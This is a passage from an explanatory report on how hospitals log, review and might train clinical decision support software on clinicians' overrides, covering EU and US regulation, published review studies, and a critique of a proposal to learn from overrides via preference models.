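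The European Commission may also narrow some of the duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that it can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for those products. Those articles include the rules on logging, the design of human oversight and the developer's retention of logs. The hospital's duties under Article 26 would remain, but a hospital can keep only the logs that its software produces.

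### US rules on feedback data

ONC (2024) created the current US certification requirements for decision support, including the minimum record of feedback described earlier. The rule applies only to the software, which must let users give feedback and let authorised staff export it. Hospitals do not have to export the record or read it.

The government has since cut these requirements back. Developers of certified software had to supply 31 facts about each predictive tool. These included who paid for it, what data it was trained on and how well it performed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). In December 2025 ASTP/ONC proposed to abolish that requirement, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks. The final rule eliminates the descriptions, often called model cards, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B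 in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

The proposal would have kept the feedback record and only renumbered its paragraph, but it would have removed the separate requirements for tamper-resistant audit logs, which show who opened or changed a patient's record. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, reports that the final rule kept every privacy and security requirement, which would include the audit log requirements.

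ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January. The older requirements, including the one on feedback, still apply in early December. A hospital that depends on the feedback export should check the final wording before the rule takes effect.

Another US law, however, has long required hospitals to review records of system activity regularly. The HIPAA Security Rule protects electronic health information, and the reviews are for security, such as catching an employee who looks up a neighbour's test results. A reviewer can do that without knowing whether any clinical decision was right.

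### The FDA and automation bias

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but in 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised in January, explains how the agency interprets these four conditions.

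Law firms' summaries seem to disagree about how the revision treats automation bias. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* says the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions that used to affect whether software met the third condition, on supporting a professional's decision. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* says the FDA still warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to over-rely on software, especially when time is short. An account in the National Law Review helps to reconcile the two. The FDA now considers urgency and the level of automation under the fourth condition, on independent review, although a remark about urgent decisions remains under the third.

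The guidance thus addresses automation bias through software design, which should give clinicians enough information to check a recommendation before acting on it. It explains which software counts as a device, but it doesn't call for hospitals to record or review overrides. A hospital's own log matters more for software that meets all four conditions, because the FDA's rules on reporting injuries caused by devices don't cover that software.

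### Keeping a validated device unchanged

Audit-only logging also keeps overrides from altering the version of the software that a regulator assessed. Suppose a manufacturer shows that its sepsis alert catches 80% of cases, and a regulator allows its sale on that evidence. At one hospital, the night staff dismiss many correct alerts for patients recovering from surgery, because they are busy and fever is common after an operation. If the manufacturer trains the alert on those dismissals, the software will learn not to flag such patients.

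The 80% figure would then describe a version that nobody uses any more. Other hospitals that installed the update would get a device shaped by the habits of one night shift, and they would struggle to notice, because an alert that never appears leaves no override in the log. An unchanged device avoids this feedback loop. The original evidence still describes the version in use, and after an injury an investigator can run that version again on the patient's data. Article 15 of the AI Act addresses such feedback loops by requiring developers of systems that keep learning to limit the risk that biased outputs will shape their later training data.

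The European Union's 2026 regulation gives developers a legal reason to avoid changing older tools. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new duties apply is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. If retraining on overrides counts as such a change, the developer must comply in full, including a formal assessment. The exemption also covers logging, so the developers with the strongest incentive to leave a tool unchanged may have no duty under the Act to keep a log for it. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

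Sánchez notes that an algorithm gives the same output for the same input, but its performance can decline unnoticed when the patients change. When outside researchers tested one sepsis model already in hospital use, it scored only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Routine use hadn't exposed the problem. Hospitals that never examine how staff respond to a tool have one less way to find out that it no longer suits their patients.

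The case for audit-only logging also depends heavily on how good the original validation was. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of cleared devices. Other kinds of testing can be informative, but freezing a device preserves the gaps in its evidence as well as the strengths. Decision support that falls outside the FDA's definition of a device may have no regulatory assessment to preserve.

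Regulators also allow some changes to devices. The FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, and the AI Act lets a system that keeps learning change in ways its developer specified at the first assessment. The danger in the sepsis example came from retraining on dismissals that nobody had examined. Reviewing those dismissals would not have altered the device, and it might have shown that the night staff were ignoring correct alerts. The case for a stable device is therefore a good argument against automatic retraining, but not against reviewing overrides.

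### Unread records and unreported harm

A hospital learns nothing from a record that nobody reads. The intensive care unit in Bern stopped sending its unhelpful early alarms because researchers analysed the log. At Cigna, the evidence of cursory sign-off stayed in company documents until journalists reported it.

Making information available doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. When ASTP/ONC proposed to abolish the descriptions of decision tools, it said it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. This is weak evidence that the descriptions went unread, since hospitals rarely publish what their staff read, but an override log could also go unread if nobody has the job of opening it. An unread log is also unlikely to deter carelessness for long, because staff will learn that nobody checks it.

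Supporters of audit-only logging can reply that someone will read the record when it matters. After an injury, investigators can open the log and ask clinicians to examine that case in depth. This reserves clinicians' scarce time for cases where something has clearly gone wrong. When an injured patient's family asks questions, that review may be enough.

The reply depends on somebody reporting the harm, and usually nobody does. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. The study is old and wasn't about decision support. With software, the share of harms that leads to an audit could be even lower, because the person reporting the injury must also suspect that a recommendation contributed to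 it. If a tool fails to flag an infection and the patient deteriorates, the staff may attribute the decline to the illness alone.

The cases that come to light may also overstate the share of harm caused by overrides. Clinic A, in the earlier example, made 40 wrong decisions, 20 by overriding right advice and 20 by accepting wrong advice. Suppose all 40 harmed a patient. The harmful overrides are conspicuous because the log shows that a doctor dismissed a correct warning, while the harmful acceptances look like ordinary care. If staff report half of the harmful overrides and a tenth of the harmful acceptances, investigators will see ten overrides and two acceptances.

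The clinic made as many errors by accepting the software's recommendations as by overriding them, and 80 of its 100 overrides were right. But from those 12 cases, a manager could conclude that overriding is five times as dangerous as accepting and tell staff to trust the software more. That would discourage the overrides that kept the clinic's error rate below the software's. Investigators could avoid this mistake by also reading a random sample of overrides and acceptances in which nobody had reported harm. They could do so without scoring any doctor or changing the device, but the hospital would no longer be logging for audit only.

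## The case for clinical review of overrides

Under audit-only logging, hospitals review overrides only after somebody reports harm. Supporters of clinical review want hospitals to start earlier, when clinicians disagree with the tool, and to treat overrides as information about both the tool and the care around it. If doctors keep overriding a recommended drug because patients can't afford it, the recommendation may be good, but the hospital has learned that some patients are going without treatment.

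### How a review works

Reviewers begin by drawing a sample, because no hospital could read every override. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* counted 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. Staff overrode 98% of them, or more than 2,200 a day. A simple random sample represents overrides as a whole fairly well but contains few of the rare kinds. If one dangerous interaction accounts for 0.5% of overrides, a sample of 200 will include it about once. Reviewers can instead sample each kind of alert separately, then weight the results by how common each kind is.

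For each case, the reviewers judge whether the recommendation was appropriate for that patient and then, separately, whether the clinician's response was. This framework, which Allison McCoy and co-workers set out in 2012, sorts cases into four cells. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, applied it to 382 medication alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse agreed on criteria for each type of alert and then read the patients' records. The numbers in the table come from Park and Chae's study.

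| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation appropriate** | Success: the physician followed good advice (13) | Non-adherence: the physician overrode good advice (15) |
| **Recommendation inappropriate** | Justified override: the physician rejected bad advice (340) | Unintended consequence: the physician followed bad advice (8) |

In the remaining six cases, the alert was inappropriate but the reviewers couldn't judge the response. The system didn't ask physicians for a reason.

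The physicians responded appropriately to 353 of the 382 alerts, or 92%, but this high score mostly reflects how poor the alerts were. Because 354 of the alerts were inappropriate, a physician who overrode every alert without reading it would have scored about 93% by the table's criteria. The physicians overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts. Park and colleagues deliberately chose alerts that physicians often overrode, so these proportions don't describe the hospital's alerts in general.

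The table also omits a common case, in which the recommendation and the override are both appropriate. For example, a drug interaction warning can be relevant to the patient, and the physician can still be right to prescribe the drug and monitor for side effects. The table's only cell for appropriate advice and an appropriate response is for cases where the physician followed the advice.

Reviewing the records also revealed overrides that the log had missed. The log marked 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden because the physician had changed or removed the order. Park and colleagues counted a case as an override if the physician placed the same order again within 48 hours, and by that definition at least 155 of the 182 were overrides. Some of those repeat orders may have been new decisions, but a hospital that relied on the log would have greatly overestimated how often physicians followed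 the advice.

The next step is to measure how far the reviewers agree with one another. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would happen by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Park and colleagues' reviewers reached 0.47 when judging the alerts and only 0.28 when judging the physicians' responses. Kappa can be this low even when reviewers usually agree. If two reviewers each call 92% of responses appropriate, they will agree on about 85% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 means they agree on about 89%. But they disagree about many of the few responses that either would criticise. The Seoul reviewers settled their differences by discussion, which produced a single verdict for each case, but another panel might have reached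 a different one. A hospital should therefore be slow to discipline a doctor over one disputed override.

Finally, the hospital has to act on the results, and the response depends on the cell. If many overrides were justified, the alert needs repair. Non-adherence may require clearer wording or a conversation with the staff. Cases in which clinicians followed bad advice are the most urgent, because the software may have caused the error.

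### Comments at two health systems

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes a lighter form of review at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The paper gives the study period as 30 months, but the dates it lists, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41. In that time the two systems displayed about 47 million alerts. Clinicians left 623,270 comments while overriding alerts and another 2,639 through a separate feedback link.

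The feedback link on each alert consists of three small faces: smiling, neutral and frowning. Clicking one opens a comment window. The software attaches the alert and patient details and immediately emails the comment to the team in charge of alerts. Override comments arrive a day later, because a program gathers them overnight, runs them through what the teams call a "Cranky Comment Algorithm" and emails the results to staff. Staff read these results every working day, investigate new problems, often by opening the patient's record, and try to reply to everyone who used the feedback link.

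Override comments are far more plentiful. Some are complaints, such as "STOP SHOWING ME THIS. STOP.", but many aren't. Rubins and colleagues classified a random sample of 200 comments, half from each source. In 22% the clinician was explaining an exception, such as "Patient discharging today". In 19% the alert had appeared when it shouldn't have, and in 14% it had gone to the wrong person.

The comments exposed several build errors, or mistakes in how staff had set up an alert. One alert warned anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, antidepressants that can interact with drugs used in anaesthesia. Someone who needed a screenshot had changed the rules so that the alert would appear for every adult, and the change reached the live system by accident. Complaints arrived through the feedback link within minutes of clinics opening, before the IT help desk passed on the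 same problem. The team fixed the error within four hours, but by then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in about 1.5 a day.

Another alert warned that a patient having heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker in the previous 24 hours. A clinician overrode it with the comment that the patient "already received beta blocker". The patient had taken carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's list. After staff added carvedilol to the list, the alert appeared 97% less often.

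Both repairs began with a clinician's objection, and neither required anyone to grade that clinician's judgement. This is probably the strongest evidence for reading overrides, but it is limited because clinicians can comment only on alerts they see. If the list had wrongly included a drug that isn't a beta blocker, the alert would not have fired for some patients who needed a beta blocker.

The volume of comments is also a problem, at roughly 500 a day across the two systems. *Why do users override alerts?* describes using a large language model to summarise override comments, which could save much of the reading. But a single comment revealed the carvedilol error, and a summary of common themes could easily leave out a complaint that only one person made.

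### Reviewing the most burdensome alerts

Vanderbilt also ran a programme, called Clickbusters, that reviewed whole alerts instead of individual comments. McCoy, Russo and colleagues describe it in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*. Clinicians and other staff volunteered to examine alerts, following ten steps. They studied an alert's rules, history and acceptance rate, then looked at a random sample of the times it had appeared, especially those when the user had not accepted it. They also read override comments, wrote to the people who saw the alert most often, and checked the clinical evidence. After discussing possible changes with the departments affected, they built and tested a new version and monitored it after release.

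Before the programme, Vanderbilt had 419 alerts that appeared a total of 488,425 times a week. Over two three-month rounds, volunteers competing for points and prizes reviewed 84 alerts in detail. This cut the weekly total by more than 70,000, or about 15%. According to the medical centre's news service, the programme's sponsors or clinical committees decided on the proposed changes, and some alerts stayed the same because they already worked well.

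These results show that staff saw fewer alerts, but not that they made better decisions. The programme also ranked alerts by a "burden" score, the number of appearances plus ten times the number of interruptive alerts that users overrode. The influenza vaccination alerts scored 39,740 + 10 × 6,681 = 106,550. An override adds the same ten points whether the clinician was right or wrong, so the score identifies unpopular alerts, some of which may be correct. The programme has to catch those in its later steps, particularly the check of the clinical evidence.

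In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic and found that 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. They took the most overridden alerts to a panel of more than 30 specialists. Four of the eight alerts with steady override rates existed to meet regulatory requirements, so the hospital couldn't simply switch them off, however often nurses dismissed them.

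Another alert, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection, had surged in April 2023. The panel wasn't familiar with the alert, and technical staff found no fault in its rules. Interviews with people at the hospital with the most overrides showed that the surge came as Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19, and that several other local factors contributed. The override counts could not have revealed this, and reading the patients' records one by one might not have either.

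### Reasons for overriding

Many systems ask clinicians to pick a reason when they override, which should help reviewers, but hospitals word the reasons differently. One US health system offers "Inaccurate allergy" where another has "Allergy is erroneous", so an analyst must match the terms by hand before comparing them. AHRQ paid for a standard classification. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues built the first version from 30 articles and 150 reasons that hospitals and software companies supplied (*An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, 2024). The validated version has six domains and 28 subdomains, and *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025) suggests short wording for each subdomain. The last column below adds what a reviewer could check.

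| Domain | Subdomains | Example wording | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice does not apply to the patient | 6 | "Already performed" | Whether the record was out of date |
| Advice came in the wrong context | 4 | "Not my role" | Who receives the alert, and when |
| Doubts about the evidence | 4 | "Outdated evidence" | Current guidelines |
| Concern about health outcomes | 4 | "Benefits outweigh risks" | The patient's own risks |
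| Patient's preferences or values | 4 | "Patient prefers alternative" | Notes of the conversation |
| Not convenient or feasible | 6 | "Not covered by insurance" | Local services and costs |

This scheme faces several obstacles to daily use. As of June 2025, nobody had tested it in a working health system, and only four people had given detailed feedback on the short wording in interviews. Existing medical code systems had no equivalent for most of the subdomains. Coding can also lose detail. If a doctor chose "Contraindication: Gastrointestinal bleeding", an analyst using the coding method favoured in the 2025 report would later see only that the patient had some contraindication. Even a precise reason doesn't identify the fault. According to the 2024 report, the software may have missed a contraindication because the patient's record was incomplete, and someone has to investigate that separately.

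Busy clinicians may pick whichever override reason closes the window fastest. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, providers chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides but typed an explanation for only 18. The most common choice, at 44%, was "will monitor as recommended". That reason is more useful to a reviewer than a general claim that benefits outweigh risks, because the reviewer can check the record for the promised blood test or follow-up visit.

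Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, found a similar pattern with an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 60% of the time. They most often said that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Samal and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors had read the advice and had sound reasons to wait. That is plausible, because the alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, and one doctor complained of not having met the patient yet. But the alert wouldn't close without a response, and another doctor typed only "x". Doctors could avoid giving a reason by choosing "remind me next visit", which they did 15% of the time.

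The trial behind these figures shows why reviewers should check what doctors did after an alert. Doctors who saw the alerts took a recommended action for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in a group whose alerts were hidden. Many of those who saw the alerts evidently dismissed them and then ordered the treatment elsewhere in the system, and a log would record those cases as overrides.

Clinicians may give more honest reasons for overrides when someone reviews them. Some people interviewed by Boxwala and colleagues in 2025 speculated that clinicians choose a reason more carefully when they expect someone to read and act on it, and otherwise pick the first option. If so, audit-only logging would degrade the evidence it is meant to preserve. Nobody has yet shown this, and expecting a reader could also make clinicians guarded. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage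 Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed radiologists about software that looks for bleeding in the brain, and 21 of 65 reported concern about their legal position when overriding the software.

### Judging without hindsight

An override is appropriate if it was justified by what was known at the time, but reviewers usually read the record when the outcome may already be known. Suppose a doctor gives an anti-inflammatory painkiller to a patient on blood thinners, despite a warning about bleeding, because other painkillers have failed. The patient might recover or might bleed. The doctor made the same decision on the same facts in both cases, but a reviewer who has read about the bleed will find it hard not to see the override as reckless, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias.

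A hospital can reduce the bias by giving reviewers only the part of the record that existed when the clinician responded, though preparing these extracts adds to the cost. Reviewers can then record a verdict on the clinician's decision before they see the outcome. They should still see the outcome afterwards, because it may be the best evidence of whether the software was right, as it was for the tetanus patient in Ho Chi Minh City. They can then use it to assess the software without changing their verdict on the clinician.

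### Adding a sample of acceptances

Reviewing overrides doesn't help with wrong advice that clinicians accept. According to McCoy, Thomas and colleagues, in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness*, most studies have examined only whether overrides were justified. Such a study would have missed the eight physicians' responses in Seoul that followed bad advice. Samal and colleagues found similar errors by accident. They looked into eight drug orders that doctors had later cancelled as mistakes, and in four of them the patient had pointed out the problem. One patient had noticed an unfamiliar blood pressure drug on a visit summary, and the doctor replied that there might have been a misunderstanding.

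A random sample of acceptances would find such errors without relying on alert patients. If a share *p* of acceptances is wrong, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If 2% of acceptances are wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of including at least one wrong acceptance. Reviewing the sample at six minutes per case would take 15 hours. If errors were rarer, the sample would need to be larger to give the same chance.

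| Share of acceptances that are wrong | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 150 acceptances, the hospital can be reasonably confident that fewer than about 2% of all acceptances are wrong. Measuring the error rate precisely requires reviewing more cases than detecting a problem does. Three errors in 150 would give an estimate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 5.7%.

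The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss half, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 150 falls from 95% to 78%. Reviewers are especially likely to miss errors if they, too, can see the software's advice and find it persuasive. They can avoid this by looking at the recommendation only after deciding what they would have done.

A hospital can find more errors per hour of review by choosing suspicious acceptances, such as orders that someone soon cancelled. Samal and colleagues found four apparent mistakes in eight records this way. But a sample chosen this way can't show how common the errors are. To estimate that, a hospital would also need to review a random sample.

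### Reviewing machine-learning and generative tools

Most of this experience comes from rule-based alerts. Rubins and colleagues left out predictive models because neither health system had yet given users an equivalent way to comment on them. The 2025 study of alarms in Bern involved a predictive model, but the researchers looked at when alarms occurred and did not have clinicians judge individual responses.

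Sorting cases into the four cells is harder when the software gives a risk score. A reviewer can check whether a patient really missed a beta blocker. If a model gives a patient a 30% risk of sepsis and sepsis never develops, the model wasn't necessarily wrong, because seven in ten such patients should not develop it. Reviewers would need to look at many patients with similar scores to see whether about 30% developed sepsis. They could still judge from a single record whether the clinician responded sensibly to a risk of that size.

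Repairing a trained model is also different, because it has no list to which staff could add a drug such as carvedilol. Short of retraining the model, a hospital can change the score that triggers an alert, when the alert appears or who receives it. For drafted messages, reviewers would need both the software's original text and the version the clinician sent. The edits would show what the clinician rejected, and reviewers could sample the drafts sent unchanged as acceptances.

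*Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy*, a proposal from October 2026, describes what regular review might involve for software that watches for dangerous side effects in children. Nurses would record whether they had assessed, escalated, resolved or deferred each alert, with a reason for any deferral. Bedside nurses would join the case reviews because they can spot bad data and awkward timing that performance statistics don't capture. Any change to the alert threshold would have to be approved, documented and reversible. The reviewers would also count cases of false reassurance.

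## The case for training AI systems on overrides

When staff in Boston and Nashville learned of a fault from an override comment, they repaired the alert by hand. Singh and colleagues want software to learn from overrides directly. They argue that most researchers treat a high override rate as a sign of a failed system and ignore the information in the overrides. When a clinician rejects a recommendation and does something else, she shows which of the two actions an expert prefers for that patient.

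Clinicians' responses to AI recommendations could provide plenty of training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. Fifty such clinicians would produce 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months, and nobody would have to pay people to label them. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a 2025 review, also recommends recording acceptances and overrides so that developers can turn false alerts into training data.

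The proposal comes from a company, Altitude, and grew out of efforts to improve clinicians' skills in a live service whose contracts pay for outcomes. Singh and colleagues say validation is under way but report no results, and their numbers are illustrative rather than trial data.

### How software learns from choices

Preference learning estimates how good different options are from the choices people make between them. Chatbot developers use it when they show raters two answers to a question and ask which is better. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a hidden score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

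**P(A chosen over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)**, where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If answers A and B have equal scores, a rater has a 50% probability of choosing A. The probability rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher and to 88% if it is 2 higher. Training works backwards from raters' choices to the scores. If raters choose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the training program adjusts the scores until A's is about 1 higher than B's. With enough comparisons, it can also estimate scores for answers that nobody has rated, and developers use those estimates to guide the chatbot.

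An override fits the same pattern, with the clinician's action as A and the recommendation as B. Singh and colleagues consider it richer than a chatbot rating because the clinician can choose something the software never proposed. A modification is especially informative. If the software recommends 10 mg of a drug and the doctor prescribes 5 mg, the recommendation was nearly right but the dose was too high. A rejection with no record of what the clinician did instead supplies B but not A, so their ideal record includes the action the clinician finally took.

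### Five types of override

Singh and colleagues distinguish five types of override, each of which should change a different part of the system.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something the software doesn't | The patient has told her he isn't taking his tablets | The patient information the software uses |
| Judgement | She has the same information and disagrees | An experienced internist rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | The estimated value of the recommended action |
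| Workflow | She agrees but can't act now | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing, and developers leave the case out of training |
| Protocol | A local rule takes priority | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The software's information about local rules |
| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to act | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug alone | The estimate of her skill, and perhaps the support she gets |

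Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software would have to infer the type from evidence such as the action they took instead, their past responses, their colleagues' responses and any reason they gave. A doctor who substitutes another drug from the same class is probably making a judgment about that particular patient. A doctor who refers every heart-failure patient elsewhere may lack confidence in treating the condition. Many cases would be ambiguous, so the software would assign a probability to each type.

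Capability overrides are the most original part of the proposal. If the software detected that the nurse practitioner in the heart-failure example lacked experience with SGLT2 inhibitors, it could keep the recommendation and add the information he needs to follow it safely, such as the patient's kidney function and potassium, a starting dose and a date for the next blood test.

Singh and colleagues want to limit the effect of financial incentives on the training data, so they prefer overrides from clinics under contracts like Medicare's ACCESS model, which pays when patients reach a target such as controlled blood pressure within a year. But clinicians in such clinics may also have had more practice at starting treatment themselves. Separating the effects of payment and skill would require data from several organisations with different contracts and overlapping levels of skill.

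### Weighting clinicians by capability

Singh and colleagues adapt the Bradley–Terry formula to predict whether a clinician will accept a recommendation:

**P(accept) = σ(β(κ) × [R(recommendation) − R(default)])**

**β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ**

R is the value of an action for a particular patient under a particular contract, and the default is the action the clinician would take without the recommendation. κ is the clinician's capability in the relevant area, from 0 to 1, and is unrelated to Cohen's kappa. Both β₀ and β₁ are positive, so β rises with capability. When β is high, the clinician's responses closely follow the difference in value, and when it is low, they are closer to coin tosses. β also determines how much each response counts during training.

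The heart-failure example shows why the weighting matters. Guidelines recommend SGLT2 inhibitors, which reduce the risk of hospitalisation for heart failure by about 26%. Singh and colleagues imagine 50 clinicians, among whom experienced internists override the recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%, for an overall rate of 55%. They don't give the group sizes, so the table below assumes sizes that produce this overall rate if each clinician receives 20 recommendations. The capability scores are also assumptions, and β₀ is 1.

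| Group | Accepted | Overridden | Capability (κ) | Weight if β₁ = 1 | Weight if β₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experienced internists | 170 | 30 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 24 mid-career nurse practitioners | 216 | 264 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 16 early-career nurse practitioners | 64 | 256 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | | | |

If every response counts equally, the 550 overrides outweigh the 450 acceptances. The difference in value that best fits these totals is ln(450 ÷ 550), or about −0.2, so the software would rank referral above starting the drug and might stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. It removes recommendations that are correct but hard to carry out, which are often the ones clinicians most need help with.

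Weighting can correct the ranking, but only if it is strong enough. With β₁ at 1, the weighted totals are about 724 for the drug and 760 against, so the software still suppresses it. With β₁ at 3, the totals are about 1,271 for and 1,181 against, which puts the drug ahead. In this example, β₁ has to be more than about 1.6 times β₀ to change the result. Singh and colleagues don't give values for either, so readers can't tell whether their proposal would correct the recommendation in their own example.

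### A flaw in the acceptance formula

The formula also can't produce the override rates in the example. If starting the drug is truly better than referral, the difference in value is positive. Because β is also positive, the formula predicts acceptance more than half the time. Lowering a clinician's capability lowers predicted acceptance towards 50% but never below it, so low capability alone can't explain an override rate of 55% or 80%.

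An 85% acceptance rate among internists requires β times the difference in value to be about 1.7, while a 20% rate among early-career nurse practitioners requires it to be about −1.4. If the drug has the same value in both groups, no positive values of β can give both results. In the formula, a clinician without the necessary skill responds almost at random, but the nurse practitioner in the example has a consistent reason to refuse.

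A simple repair would be to subtract a penalty for difficulty, which would be larger for less experienced clinicians. If β times the difference in value is 0.5 and the penalty is 1.9, the formula predicts acceptance about 20% of the time. But a less valuable drug with a smaller penalty would produce the same 20%, so the developers would need other evidence to tell the two apart. For example, they could give early-career clinicians a dosing plan. If those clinicians begin to accept the recommendation, lack of skill or confidence was probably the obstacle.

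### Circular capability scores

The software also has to estimate each clinician's capability. Singh and colleagues propose alternating between two steps. In the first, the software scores each clinician by how well its current estimates of the actions' values predict that clinician's responses. In the second, it updates those estimates, giving more weight to clinicians with higher scores. A clinician who agrees with the software's current ranking would therefore tend to get a high score, even if the ranking is wrong.

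Suppose training begins with equal weights, as in the heart-failure example, and the software ranks referral slightly above the drug. The early-career nurse practitioners override most often, so they best match this ranking and get a capability score of 1. The internists, who mostly accept the drug, get a score of 0, and so do the mid-career nurse practitioners, whose responses are only slightly better than evenly split. With β₁ at 3, which gave the right answer when the capability scores were realistic, the weighted totals are 1,318 against the drug and 642 for it. Further rounds of training keep referral ahead because the least experienced clinicians have the most influence.

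Singh and colleagues recognise that training could settle on a consistent but wrong answer. They would start with rough capability scores based on clinicians' credentials and experience, which could help prevent this. But they also plan to weight all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks, while guidelines supply the recommendations. *A Dynamic Model of Human-ML Collaboration* describes a similar general difficulty with software that learns from human decisions and then influences later ones. It is often hard to know whether the process is approaching the right answer without independent evidence of what that answer is.

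### False endorsements and shared habits

Acceptances can also be poor training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. If a clinician accepts wrong advice without checking it, the training data will contain a false endorsement. The clinician in the earlier example who accepts 95% of recommendations is also easy to predict, so the software might score her as highly capable. Singh and colleagues would look for people whose responses hardly vary and check whether their acceptances lead to good outcomes. Until those outcomes are known, her acceptances would count as much as carefully considered ones.

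Edited drafts present the same problem. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, point out that a clinician may make few changes because the draft is accurate or because she hardly read it. They also cite a study in which AI and human staff extracted hospital quality measures from patient records. When the two disagreed, the human was wrong nearly half the time. They recommend settling such disagreements before treating the human's answer as correct.

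Weighting by capability doesn't help if the most capable clinicians share a bad habit. If senior doctors at a hospital all undertreat the same condition, giving their responses more weight will teach the software that habit faster. Singh and colleagues warn that this could affect some patient groups more than others. If experienced doctors override a recommendation more often for minority patients without a clinical reason, the software may learn to recommend different care for those patients. The proposal has no safeguard against this, and they say it needs one before wide use.

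### Recommendations that disappear

A suppressed recommendation is hard to recover, because clinicians can't accept or override what they never see. Singh and colleagues imagine an organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override referral recommendations, and the software shows those recommendations less often. Some patients who need a cardiologist then get worse, but nothing in their records connects their worsening heart failure to the missing recommendation.

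Meanwhile, the usual measures would look excellent because overrides would fall, the software would predict clinicians' responses well and the capability scores would stabilize. A hospital that treated the falling override rate as proof of improvement would be wrong.

### Successful warnings that look wrong

Even if every clinician responded carefully, patients' outcomes could be misleading training data. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. The alerts prompt treatment that prevents 40 of those cases, leaving 20. The model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the predicted event, appears to be 20% when it would have been 60% without the treatment. If developers retrain the model on these outcomes, it will learn that such patients are at low risk.

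*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this effect in a model that predicts low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the prediction looks like a false alarm. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) used simulations to estimate the size of this distortion. When a tool raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, its real accuracy did not change, but its apparent positive predictive value was off by about 65% of the true value, and its apparent sensitivity (the share of events it predicted) by about 40%.

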